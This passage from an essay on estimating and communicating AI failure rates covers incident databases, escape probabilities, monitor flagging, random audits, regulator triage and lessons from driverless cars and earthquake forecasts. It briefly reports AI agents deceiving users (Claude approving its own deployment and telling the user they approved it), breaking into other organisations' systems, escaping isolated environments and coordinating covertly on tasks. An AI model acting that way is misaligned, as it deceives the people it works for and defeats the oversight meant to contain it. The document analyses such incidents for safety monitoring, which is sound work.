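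The increase in July also needs careful interpretation. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), reported 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. It put the average at 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7, compared with a peak of 10.5 a day in March. The July increase therefore mostly reversed a decline since the spring.

Greater use cannot explain a doubling within a month, because at Epoch's rate capacity grows by about 14% a month. The agents may have become worse behaved. But OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in July that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and users who had read the news may have been more likely to notice similar behaviour and post about it.

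Over a longer period, exposure could explain much more. The Observatory's daily count rose about 5.6-fold in the roughly nine months between the first month of data and early August. Capacity growing at Epoch's rate would have increased about 3.1-fold over the same period. If use grew in step with capacity, changes in the failure rate and in people's willingness to report would together account for the remaining factor of 1.8. This calculation is very rough, because people who post on X may not be typical agent users, but it shows that worse behaviour may account for only a small part of a large rise.

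The collection is more useful as evidence that a particular failure can happen. In one case, Claude wrote itself a message approving a website's deployment, deployed the site and told the user that they had approved it. Developers can learn what to test for from a single well-documented case like this, even though nobody knows how often it happens.

### What incident reports leave out

Developers know much more about an incident than a screenshot can show, but companies decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined what companies and other investigators included in their reports on 22 incidents between January 2025 and September 2026. Each incident had an account from the developer, an evaluator or a government body. Only one occurred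 in a deployed product. The rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training, perhaps partly because developers watch their agents more closely there.

Bouke divides the chance that an agent escapes its limits on a given attempt into two parts:

e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and b is the chance that the attempt succeeds. An agent that tries once in 100 attempts, behind a barrier that fails once in 100 times, escapes once in 10,000 attempts. So does an agent that tries once in 10,000 attempts with no barrier at all. The first agent needs better training, while the second mostly needs a barrier, and a count of escapes cannot tell the developer which one it has.

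The incident reports rarely contain enough information to separate the two. They describe the attempt that succeeded, but usually not how many attempts came before it or how many the barrier stopped. In 19 of the 22 incidents, the agent had an open route to the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, so b was probably high, but nobody can calculate it.

Nine reports do not make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits. This matters because six of the incidents involved tasks that were impossible without breaking the rules. A second reader, working independently, agreed with the first on this question only 55% of the time. Five reports do not mention whether the agent stopped or tried to stop. In one that does, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so did not work.

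Most reports on incidents during evaluations also omit the date the problem was detected. Detection and disclosure can take a long time. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government statistics portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI detected this on August 11, and the public learned of it on September 24. With delays like these, the most recent months in any record will look safer than they were.

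A report can be informative about rates even without a count of runs. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach states that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Bouke calculates the ratio as

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47,

so a task that no model had solved was 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. The number of tasks discussed cancels out. This does not give the chance of a breach in any one run, but it does identify a class of task with a much higher rate of unauthorised coordination.

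### Distressed users and the conversations that go wrong

A company that operates a chatbot can count its users as well as the chatbot's failures. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

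OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians to define the warning signs, then estimated how often they appeared in conversations. The company warned that because the signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. For example, if the detection method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.15% figure and exceed the 0.07% figure.

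The figures also measure distress, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been suicidal even if they had never used a chatbot, and some may have received good advice from it. To calculate an incident rate, an analyst has to know how often the chatbot responded badly.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to estimate this as an example of their own method, which also comes from epidemiology. Analysts first write a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count and over what period. They then estimate the trend in exposure and the trend in harm, and divide one by the other. The results lead to four categories:

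| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A risk is "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak to establish either trend. An escalating risk needs an urgent response, while a concentrating one calls for protecting the smaller group still exposed. A mitigating risk needs continued monitoring in case the safeguards stop working, and a receding one may need nothing new.

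In one example, Mengesha and colleagues set out to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. They estimated the weekly number of US chatbot users from web traffic and company announcements, and assumed that 0.15% of them had such a conversation each week. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

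For the share that went wrong, they relied on OpenAI's tests of successive models. They estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesirable response 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying each month's conversations by the relevant share gave about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the public databases, with very different results:

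| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| People harmed in those entries, without duplicates or general stories | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| Cases counted in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | over × 5,000 |
| Estimated bad conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad conversations as a share of relevant ones | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

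Almost all of the large rise in the AI Incident Database came from two entries that described large groups of people or chatbots. One of them covered OpenAI's estimate of the number of suicidal users. Depending on which row they read, readers could conclude that the problem had grown dramatically or that chatbots had become nearly twice as safe.

Mengesha and colleagues classify the risk as mitigating because exposure tripled while harm grew more slowly. They gave each estimate a margin of error and simulated the possible outcomes, which yielded a 59% probability that the risk is mitigating, 10% that it is escalating and 32% that it is unclassifiable. They stress that a mitigating risk can still cause more total harm each year, as this one did.

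The fall in the rate is less well supported than the simulation suggests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share. The whole improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's test results. OpenAI tested deliberately difficult conversations, where failures are probably more common than in ordinary ones. Other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace. The simulation also treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, although both estimates depend on the same number of conversations.

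Better data would have to come from the companies, and even they do not detect every incident automatically. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

### Crashes per million miles

Driverless cars offer the best-developed example of a real incident rate, because companies record every mile and human drivers provide a comparison. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* in 2023. They compared the company's cars, driving with nobody at the wheel, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

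| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.41 | 2.78 | −85% |
| Reported to police | 2.1 | 4.85 | −57% |

The injury rate was based on only three crashes. Under the Poisson model, three crashes in 7.1 million miles are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2 per million miles, which is still less than half the human rate. Waymo has since published figures for 127 million miles driven through September 2025, which show its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark.

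The human figures may be inaccurate because many drivers never report their crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even minor contact. The US road safety agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human benchmark would fall from 2.78 to about 1.9, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 85% to 78%. An error in the correction would change the size of that advantage but probably not reverse it.

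Driving conditions are harder to match. Waymo chooses where its cars operate and can withdraw them in bad weather. Its cars are also newer than most, and the human average includes people who drive drunk or exhausted. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis may care about that average, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different benchmark.

Researchers have used insurance claims to address some of these objections. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo and colleagues from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compares liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. But Waymo employees helped write both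 studies, so independent researchers should repeat them with full access to the data.

Developers of AI agents have no human failure rate to compare their agents against, because businesses do not publish how often their employees cause failures such as deleting a customer's database. A developer can therefore show that its agents are improving, but not that they are safer than the people they replace.

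Even Waymo's record is too short to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the same calculation as for a safety test with no failures, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars do better. Waymo changes its software many times over that distance, so the resulting rate would be an average over many versions.

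## Where to direct monitoring

A company that knows its failure rate still has to choose which runs its staff should check. The benefit of choosing carefully depends on how well it can tell risky runs from safe ones in advance.

### Predicting single failures

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict which questions a language model would get wrong. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. A puzzle about someone's false belief might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. An AI model scored 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on every scale and on how hard the answer was to guess. A statistical program then learned, for each of 15 language models, which combinations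 of scores tended to go with wrong answers.

Researchers usually measure such predictions by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. A model's average accuracy has an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives every question the same risk. Zhou and colleagues did much better, and also compared their method with a language model trained to predict the results directly from the text:

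| Questions | Demand scores | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of task | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The predictions became less accurate on unfamiliar material, especially for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in their data, which covered only some combinations of demands and included few very hard questions. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because people keep finding new uses for AI.

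Agents add a further difficulty because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses no information from individual runs and only rates the second task as riskier has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 runs, but it cannot predict which attempts at either task will fail.

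Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same pattern in about 80,000 runs by coding agents based on three Llama models. They compared predictors that read the beginning of a run with one that knew only how often that model failed at that task:

| Information used | AUROC, all runs together | AUROC, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
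| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate only | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In another collection, of 67,000 runs by a larger model, predictors did no better than chance at telling which runs of the same task would fail, even after 20 turns. Reading the model's internal activations early in a run did not help much either.

More recent models give similar results. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 500 programming tasks. A score based only on how often other models failed a task had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors that used the run itself. Adding information from the run did not measurably improve predictions that already accounted for the task and the model.

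The run still makes a difference. In a pilot with two older Llama models, which attempted each task at least four times, differences between tasks explained 53% of the variation in results. Another 42% came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same task, which the predictors could hardly detect. A company can therefore learn a lot about which tasks are risky, but it can't tell much early on about which attempt will go wrong.

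All of these studies predict ordinary failures, such as a wrong answer or an unfixed bug. Nobody has shown that database deletions are equally predictable. A monitor doesn't have to predict a deletion if it can recognise the command and block it in time. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

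### A flag that is usually wrong

Suppose the invented company uses a predictor to flag 0.1% of its 10 million monthly runs, and those 10,000 runs contain five of the ten serious failures. Reviewing them at $2 each costs $20,000. If the reviewers stop all five failures, they save $250,000. The other 9,995 flagged runs are harmless, so the flag is wrong 99.95% of the time, but the company still gains $230,000 a month. Reviewing 10,000 runs at random would cost the same and save about $500 on average.

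Reviewers who see one failure in every 2,000 runs may become careless, but the reviews would cover their cost even if they stopped only 8% of the failures reviewed. Delays matter more, because the benefit disappears if waiting for review costs customers more than $23 per harmless flagged run. Reviewing runs after they finish avoids the delay, but then the company can reduce losses only where the damage can still be repaired.

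How many runs should it flag? Suppose the company ranks all its runs by risk:

| Runs | Number | Serious failures | Most that one review can save on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 0.1% | 10,000 | 5 | $25 |
| Next 0.9% | 90,000 | 2 | $1.11 |
| Remaining 99% | 9,900,000 | 3 | 1.5 cents |

Under the cost-loss rule, a $2 review is worthwhile only in the first group. A manager who looked at the riskiest 1% as a whole could miss this, because reviews there save $3.50 on average, more than the $2 cost. Reviewing all 100,000 of those runs would still make money, but the monthly gain would fall from $230,000 to $150,000.

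A flag that finds half the failures in 0.1% of runs is a strong one, despite all its false alarms. If the risk scores of failing and harmless runs follow bell curves of equal width, the flag needs an AUROC of about 0.986. Less accurate flags of the same size would do much worse:

| AUROC | Share of failures in the riskiest 0.1% of runs | Monthly saving from $20,000 of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.6% | $8,000 |
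| 0.84 | 4.6% | $23,000 |
| 0.92 | 13% | $67,000 |
| 0.986 | 50% | $250,000 |

If serious failures were as predictable as the wrong answers Zhou and colleagues studied, the reviews would barely pay for themselves on familiar tasks and lose money on new benchmarks.

Risk does not have to follow a bell curve, and a simple rule about the type of run can sometimes find risky runs better than an elaborate score. Anthropic's narrow scan of cybersecurity tests found six of the seven runs behind its four incidents, though it covered only 0.03% as many transcripts as its later search. That scan targeted a known danger, so its success doesn't show that the company could have found the next danger as easily.

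### Catching failures and estimating rates

Reviewing only the riskiest runs would catch the most failures, but those runs fail far more often than runs overall. A company that also wants to estimate how often failures occur would therefore need to choose runs differently.

Stratified sampling solves this problem. The company divides its runs into classes, picks runs at random within each class, and weights each class's result by its share of all runs. With two classes,

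overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂,

where W is a class's share of all runs and p is its failure rate.

Serious failures are rare, so near misses make a better example. Suppose 1% of the company's runs use powerful permissions, and one in ten of those involves a near miss. Among the other 99%, the rate is one in 10,000. The overall rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%.

The company can afford 10,000 reviews. A simple random sample would contain only about 100 runs with powerful permissions and 11 near misses, too few for a precise estimate. The most precise division is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If reviews cost the same in both classes, each class receives reviews in proportion to

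W × √(p(1 − p)).

The square root is the standard deviation of the results within a class. A class gets more reviews if it is larger or if its results vary more, since a few reviews are enough when nearly every run gives the same result. Here the formula gives 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for the risky class and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the rest, so the risky class gets about 23% of the reviews:

| Choice of 10,000 runs | Risky class | All other runs | Standard error, as a share of the true rate |
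|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 100 | about 9,900 | 30% |
| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 13% |
| Neyman allocation | 2,326 | 7,674 | 12% |

A simple random sample would need about 66,000 reviews to match the precision of Neyman allocation. The company would not know the two rates exactly, since it is trying to measure them, but the even split shows that a rough guess can work almost as well.

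The Neyman sample would contain about 233 near misses, or 2.3% of the runs reviewed. Without the weights, that percentage would overstate the company's near-miss rate 21-fold.

If the company wanted only to catch near misses, it would use all 10,000 reviews on the risky class. It would find about 1,000 near misses, over four times as many, but would learn nothing about the other 99% of its runs.

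For serious failures, the two aims conflict even more. To catch as many as possible, the company should review the 10,000 flagged runs. Neyman allocation for estimating the rate would put 97% of the reviews on unflagged runs, because there are so many more of them. Even then, the standard error would be about seven times the true rate, so the estimate would be useless. The company has to estimate the rate in other ways, such as from failures that surface without review or from the separate steps that lead to a failure.

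### Why some checks must be random

A company that reviews only flagged runs cannot tell how many failures its flag misses. In the example, it would find five failures a month and might underestimate its failure rate by half.

The trend can be even more misleading than the total. Suppose an update changes how the agents fail, and serious failures rise from 10 to 12 a month while those in flagged runs fall from 5 to 2. The company counts only the failures in flagged runs, so this looks like a 60% improvement. If it then retrains the flag on the reviewed runs, the training data will not include the 10 failures that the old version missed. Customers may report some of them, but the share they report can also change.

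Reviewing some randomly chosen unflagged runs lets the company check its own flag, but a small random audit can reveal only large problems. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 unflagged runs a month, at a cost of $2,000. If an unnoticed flaw affects one unflagged run in 1,000, the audit has a 63% chance of finding a case in the first month and a 95% chance within three. But a year without a serious failure in the audit would show only that the rate among unflagged runs is probably below one in 4,000, which could still mean about 2,500 failures a month. An audit of this size could not detect a rise from five to ten failures a month.

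An automatic judge can extend a random audit to many more runs if people check some of its work. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones. The method raises an alarm when the risk has increased and limits the chance of a false alarm.

The basic correction uses a human-checked sample to adjust the judge's rate. Suppose a judge reads a million randomly chosen runs and labels 0.13% of them near misses. People then check a random 10,000 of those runs and find 15 near misses, while the judge had labelled 17. The judge therefore overcounts by about two in 10,000, or 0.02 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 0.11%. The human sample alone would have given 0.15%, because by chance it contained more near misses than the full set would predict. The correction works best when the judge is usually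 right. People must also check runs that the judge considered harmless, or they will find its false alarms but none of the near misses it overlooked.

### When priorities change what people report

Regulators face a similar choice when they receive more incident reports than they can investigate. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a regulator with enough capacity for about half its workload. Every month it received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. Each report had a cost to investigate, a potential damage, and an "accessibility" score for how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. The priority of a report was

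log(1 + accessibility × damage).

Cebrian and colleagues compared four policies, running each one 100 times over 15 simulated months. The regulator could take reports in order of arrival, choose them at random, start with the highest priorities, or balance priority against variety in the types of risk. Dividing the average damage by the average cost shows roughly how much each policy achieves with a fixed budget:

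| Policy | Average potential damage per report handled | Average cost | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority and variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Investigating the highest-priority reports first found three times as much damage per report as investigating them in order of arrival. Those reports also took more of the budget to investigate, so the gain for a fixed budget was closer to 2.4-fold. Adding variety to the selection reduced the gain by only about 5%. That difference may be due to chance, because damage in the simulation was heavy-tailed. Random selection beat order of arrival by a larger margin, even though neither policy uses information about damage.

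Cebrian and colleagues then let the regulator's choices affect later reports. In this version, each group's incentive to report rises when the regulator handles more of its reports than expected, and falls when it handles fewer:

new incentive = old incentive × (1 + γ × (share handled − share expected)).

The constant γ sets how quickly people react, and the incentive always stays between 0.5 and 1.5. For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and everyone expects the regulator to handle half their reports, but it handles 80% of experts' reports and 30% of users'. If both incentives started at 1, the experts' would reach its maximum in three months, and the users' would fall by almost half in six. If reporting followed the incentives, user reports would drop from 25 a month to about 13.

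In the simulation, each type of risk also became less common when the regulator dealt with it and more common when the regulator neglected it. Experts reported more while the other groups reported less. Security and alignment problems declined, but problems with content moderation and user experience returned. A regulator that relied on the number of reports could think these neglected problems were disappearing while they were becoming more common.

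These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues gave expert reports the highest typical damage, so a policy based partly on damage was bound to favour them. They also assigned user experience and content moderation problems only to ordinary users, so a regulator that neglected users would inevitably neglect those problems too. The simulation shows how such a feedback loop could work, but not how strongly real people react when a regulator ignores them.

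Cebrian and colleagues also tried the method on about 152,000 ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. They used a toxicity detector to estimate damage and conversation length to estimate accessibility. Again, the priority policy dealt with the highest-scoring cases early, as any policy that sorts by score would. Toxicity scores are also a poor measure of harm, since an insult can score higher than a polite answer containing dangerous advice. The researchers also could not test the feedback loop, because the conversations were not reports and nobody was waiting for a regulator to respond.

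A regulator could still guard against the loop by setting aside some of its budget for randomly chosen reports. Based on the simulation's figures, using a tenth of the budget this way would reduce the total damage addressed by only about 5%. Every group would have some chance of a response, and the regulator would have a sample of the reports that its priorities would otherwise exclude.

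## How people understand and use stated probabilities

A company's staff can use a failure rate once they have measured it, but customers, investors and the public depend on the company to disclose it, and they may misunderstand what it means. Most of the evidence on how people interpret such numbers comes from weather, climate and earthquake forecasts.

### A 30% chance of what?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) surveyed 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York for *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*. Each person chose the best and worst of three explanations of a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow: that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Forecasters mean the third. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities, where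 the most common answer was 30% of the time. The Europeans most often chose the correct explanation as the worst. A few people thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

People who had spent a larger share of their lives with such forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (the correlation was 0.2). Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, report similar results from a later survey of 1,004 people, representative of the German population. In that survey, 23% chose the correct meaning and 47% thought the percentage referred to the area. Even among 144 experts at the German weather service, 23% got it wrong.

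The main problem was that people did not know the reference class, the set of cases that the percentage refers to. Most people in the five cities could restate 30% as three in ten. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many of them thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters. When he said that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, people seemed less anxious about the drug.

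Misunderstanding a rain forecast makes little difference to when people would take an umbrella. Those who chose the correct meaning would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, and those who thought the percentage referred to the region would take one at 51%. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding a sentence to the forecast explaining what the percentage does and does not refer to, but they did not test this wording.

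Leaving the number out can be worse. Fleischhut and colleagues also asked how often a day-ahead forecast of a summer thunderstorm, given without a probability, is wrong. The right answer was about eight times in ten, but the typical guess was four in ten, and the experts' typical guess was five in ten. People who aren't given an error rate guess one, and in this case they trusted the forecast too much.

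### Words and frequencies

Organisations that dislike bare numbers often use phrases such as "very likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives each phrase a numerical range. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of these phrases with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability each one was meant to convey.

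In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90%, but Budescu's university, Fordham, reports that the vast majority of readers put it at around 70%, even though they had the IPCC's table of definitions. A second group, chosen at random, saw the range right after each phrase and did much better, with twice the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. An AI company that defines "rare" in an appendix should therefore not expect readers to apply the definition.

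The IPCC's vocabulary would also be too coarse for AI. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. It would include both the invented company's actual failure rate, which results in ten serious failures a month, and a rate of 0.9%, which would result in 90,000.

Psychologists have also compared percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one group. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* describes a classic example, in which ten people in 1,000 have a disease. A test is positive for eight of the ten and for 95 of the 990 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has an 8-in-103 chance of being ill, or about 8%. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 experiments, people solved about half of such problems when given counts, and fewer when given percentages.

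Later results were less impressive. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) combined twenty years of research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* and found that stating probabilities as counts raised the share of correct answers from 4% to only 24%. In a separate experiment with 342 college students, counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

The same difficulty arises with the invented company's flag for risky runs. If the company says that the flag catches 50% of serious failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, a customer might conclude that a flagged run has a 50% chance of failing. Ten of the month's 10 million runs fail, and the flag marks five of those, along with 9,995 harmless runs, so a flagged run's chance of failing is actually five in 10,000. Many readers would miscalculate this chance even with the counts in front of them,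 so the company should state it too.

### False alarms and trust

Nearly all warnings about rare events turn out to be false alarms, and people may start to ignore them. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tests this with a game in which 354 students managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 20%.

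A computer advised most players when to salt. For some groups it did so at a 10% chance of freezing, which produced many false alarms, and for others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the advised groups also saw the probability itself:

| Chance at which the computer advised salting | Advice that proved a false alarm | Expected cost a night, advice only | Expected cost a night, advice and probability |
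|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Players who received only a temperature forecast also had average costs of $1,084, compared with $920 for perfect decisions. At the 20% threshold, showing the probability cut the avoidable cost from $130 to $71 a night and made players more likely to follow the advice. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms had no significant effect on avoidable cost, trust or how often players followed the advice.

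An authority that leaves the odds out of its warnings to keep them simple may get less compliance. But showing people the odds did not make them cautious enough. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, players often left the roads untreated when salting was the better choice, even when they saw both the advice and the odds.

The game also tested warnings under more favorable conditions than an AI company's customers would face. Its players saw the outcome every morning, and about four in ten warnings came true. The invented company's flag is wrong 99.95% of the time, so a customer could see hundreds of warnings without a real failure. The experiment does not show whether stating odds of one in 2,000 would keep that customer's attention or give them a reason to switch the warnings off.

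### One week or thirty years

The same risk can look negligible or serious depending on the period. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, argued that people neglect seat belts because they consider one trip at a time, and the chance of dying on any one trip is too small to worry about. A 1985 article, *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, put that chance at about one in 4 million. Over some 50,000 trips in a lifetime, it said, about one person in 140 dies in a car accident and one in three suffers a disabling injury. (The figures do not quite fit together, since 50,000 trips at one in 4 million would kill about one person in 80.)

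Slovic and a colleague wrote seat-belt advertisements about the lifetime risk and showed them to several hundred volunteers. The volunteers only answered questionnaires, so the study did not measure whether they wore seat belts afterwards.

Japan has used both long and short periods to describe the danger from the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone along its southern coast. In 2024 the official estimate was a 70 to 80% chance of a great earthquake there within 30 years. If the rate is constant, that is about a one in 1,000 chance in any given week.

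On August 8, 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck at the western end of the zone, and the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory for a possible great earthquake there. The agency put the chance of one within a week at about one in several hundred, using a base rate from past earthquakes. Of 1,437 earthquakes worldwide with a magnitude of at least 7, six were followed within seven days by one of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area. That is about one in 240, roughly four times the ordinary weekly chance.

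The government asked people to carry on with normal life for a week, check their supplies, furniture and escape routes, and be ready to leave at once, but it did not ask them to evacuate. Some organisations went further. The prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia, a railway slowed its bullet trains along part of the coast, and some seaside towns closed their beaches at the height of the holiday season. The week passed without a great earthquake, and the government ended its special request on August 15.

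Japan has a similar system for the trenches off Hokkaido and the Sanriku coast in the north. The government issued its first advisory there on December 9, 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, and put the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake within a week at about one in 100. It again asked people to check supplies and be ready to flee. No earthquake of that size occurred that week.

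These requests fit the cost-loss rule. Checking an escape route takes almost no effort, so it can be worthwhile at odds of one in several hundred, whereas a week without tourists is expensive. Japan also decided the responses in advance. The Nankai system has a higher alert level for use after a magnitude 8 earthquake in part of the zone, when past cases suggest a roughly one in 15 chance that another will follow within a week. At that level, coastal residents who could not outrun a tsunami would evacuate for a week.

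When the chance of a great earthquake is one in several hundred, more than 99% of such advisories will be false alarms, so the agency has to say so in the advisory. If people hear only "great earthquake" and then nothing happens, they may conclude the scientists were wrong.

Earlier Japanese forecasts had the opposite problem. Mizrahi and colleagues report that Japan issued aftershock forecasts after 15 earthquakes between 1998 and 2016, giving the chance of smaller earthquakes but not allowing for a stronger one. Residents needed to know both chances. In 2016, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Kumamoto 28 hours after one of magnitude 6.5. Japan then stopped issuing these forecasts for the first week after an earthquake.

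Researchers know less about how people respond to earthquake forecasts than about how to calculate them. Much of the user testing has taken place in New Zealand, and recent studies in Europe and the United States have examined how a forecast's format changes people's sense of risk. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, two remaining challenges are to help people turn a small chance of disaster into suitable action and to find out how forecasts affect their emotions, behaviour and well-being. The 20 experts they consulted agreed that forecasters should design their messages with the people who will use them.

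### Wording an AI failure rate

"Our agents fail once in a million" is at least as ambiguous as the rain forecast. It could mean that every run has the same chance of failing, or that one kind of task in a million fails every time, which would be disastrous for a customer who performs that task daily. A reader might also wrongly conclude that one customer in a million is affected. If each customer makes 1,000 runs a month, about one customer in 1,000 is affected each month.

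The invented company can state its rate in three ways, all of them correct:

| Statement | Decision it serves | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One serious failure in a million runs | Whether a safeguard is worth its price per run, or a new version is safer than the old one | How much harm occurs in total |
| Ten serious failures a month | How many investigators to employ and how much money to set aside | Whether failures rose because use grew |
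| A 99.995% chance of at least one this month | Whether the company needs a response plan | Any improvement, since halving the failures leaves the chance at 99.3% |

None of these suits a customer, who needs to know the risk from their own use over a reasonable period. If one in a million runs destroys a database, a customer with 1,000 runs a month has about a 1.2% chance of losing one in a year and 6% in five years. If the loss would cost $50,000, a backup that prevents it is worth up to $600 a year. Customers could work this out from the one-in-a-million rate, but if Slovic and colleagues are right, many may be reassured by the small number and not do the calculation.

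A fuller statement might read: "From July to September, our customers' agents completed 30 million runs. Thirty of those runs, or one in a million, destroyed data that the customer could not recover. About one customer in 1,000 was affected each month. Because there were so few failures, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.4 per million runs." The statement should then recommend an offline backup, because players in the road game did best when they had both odds and advice.

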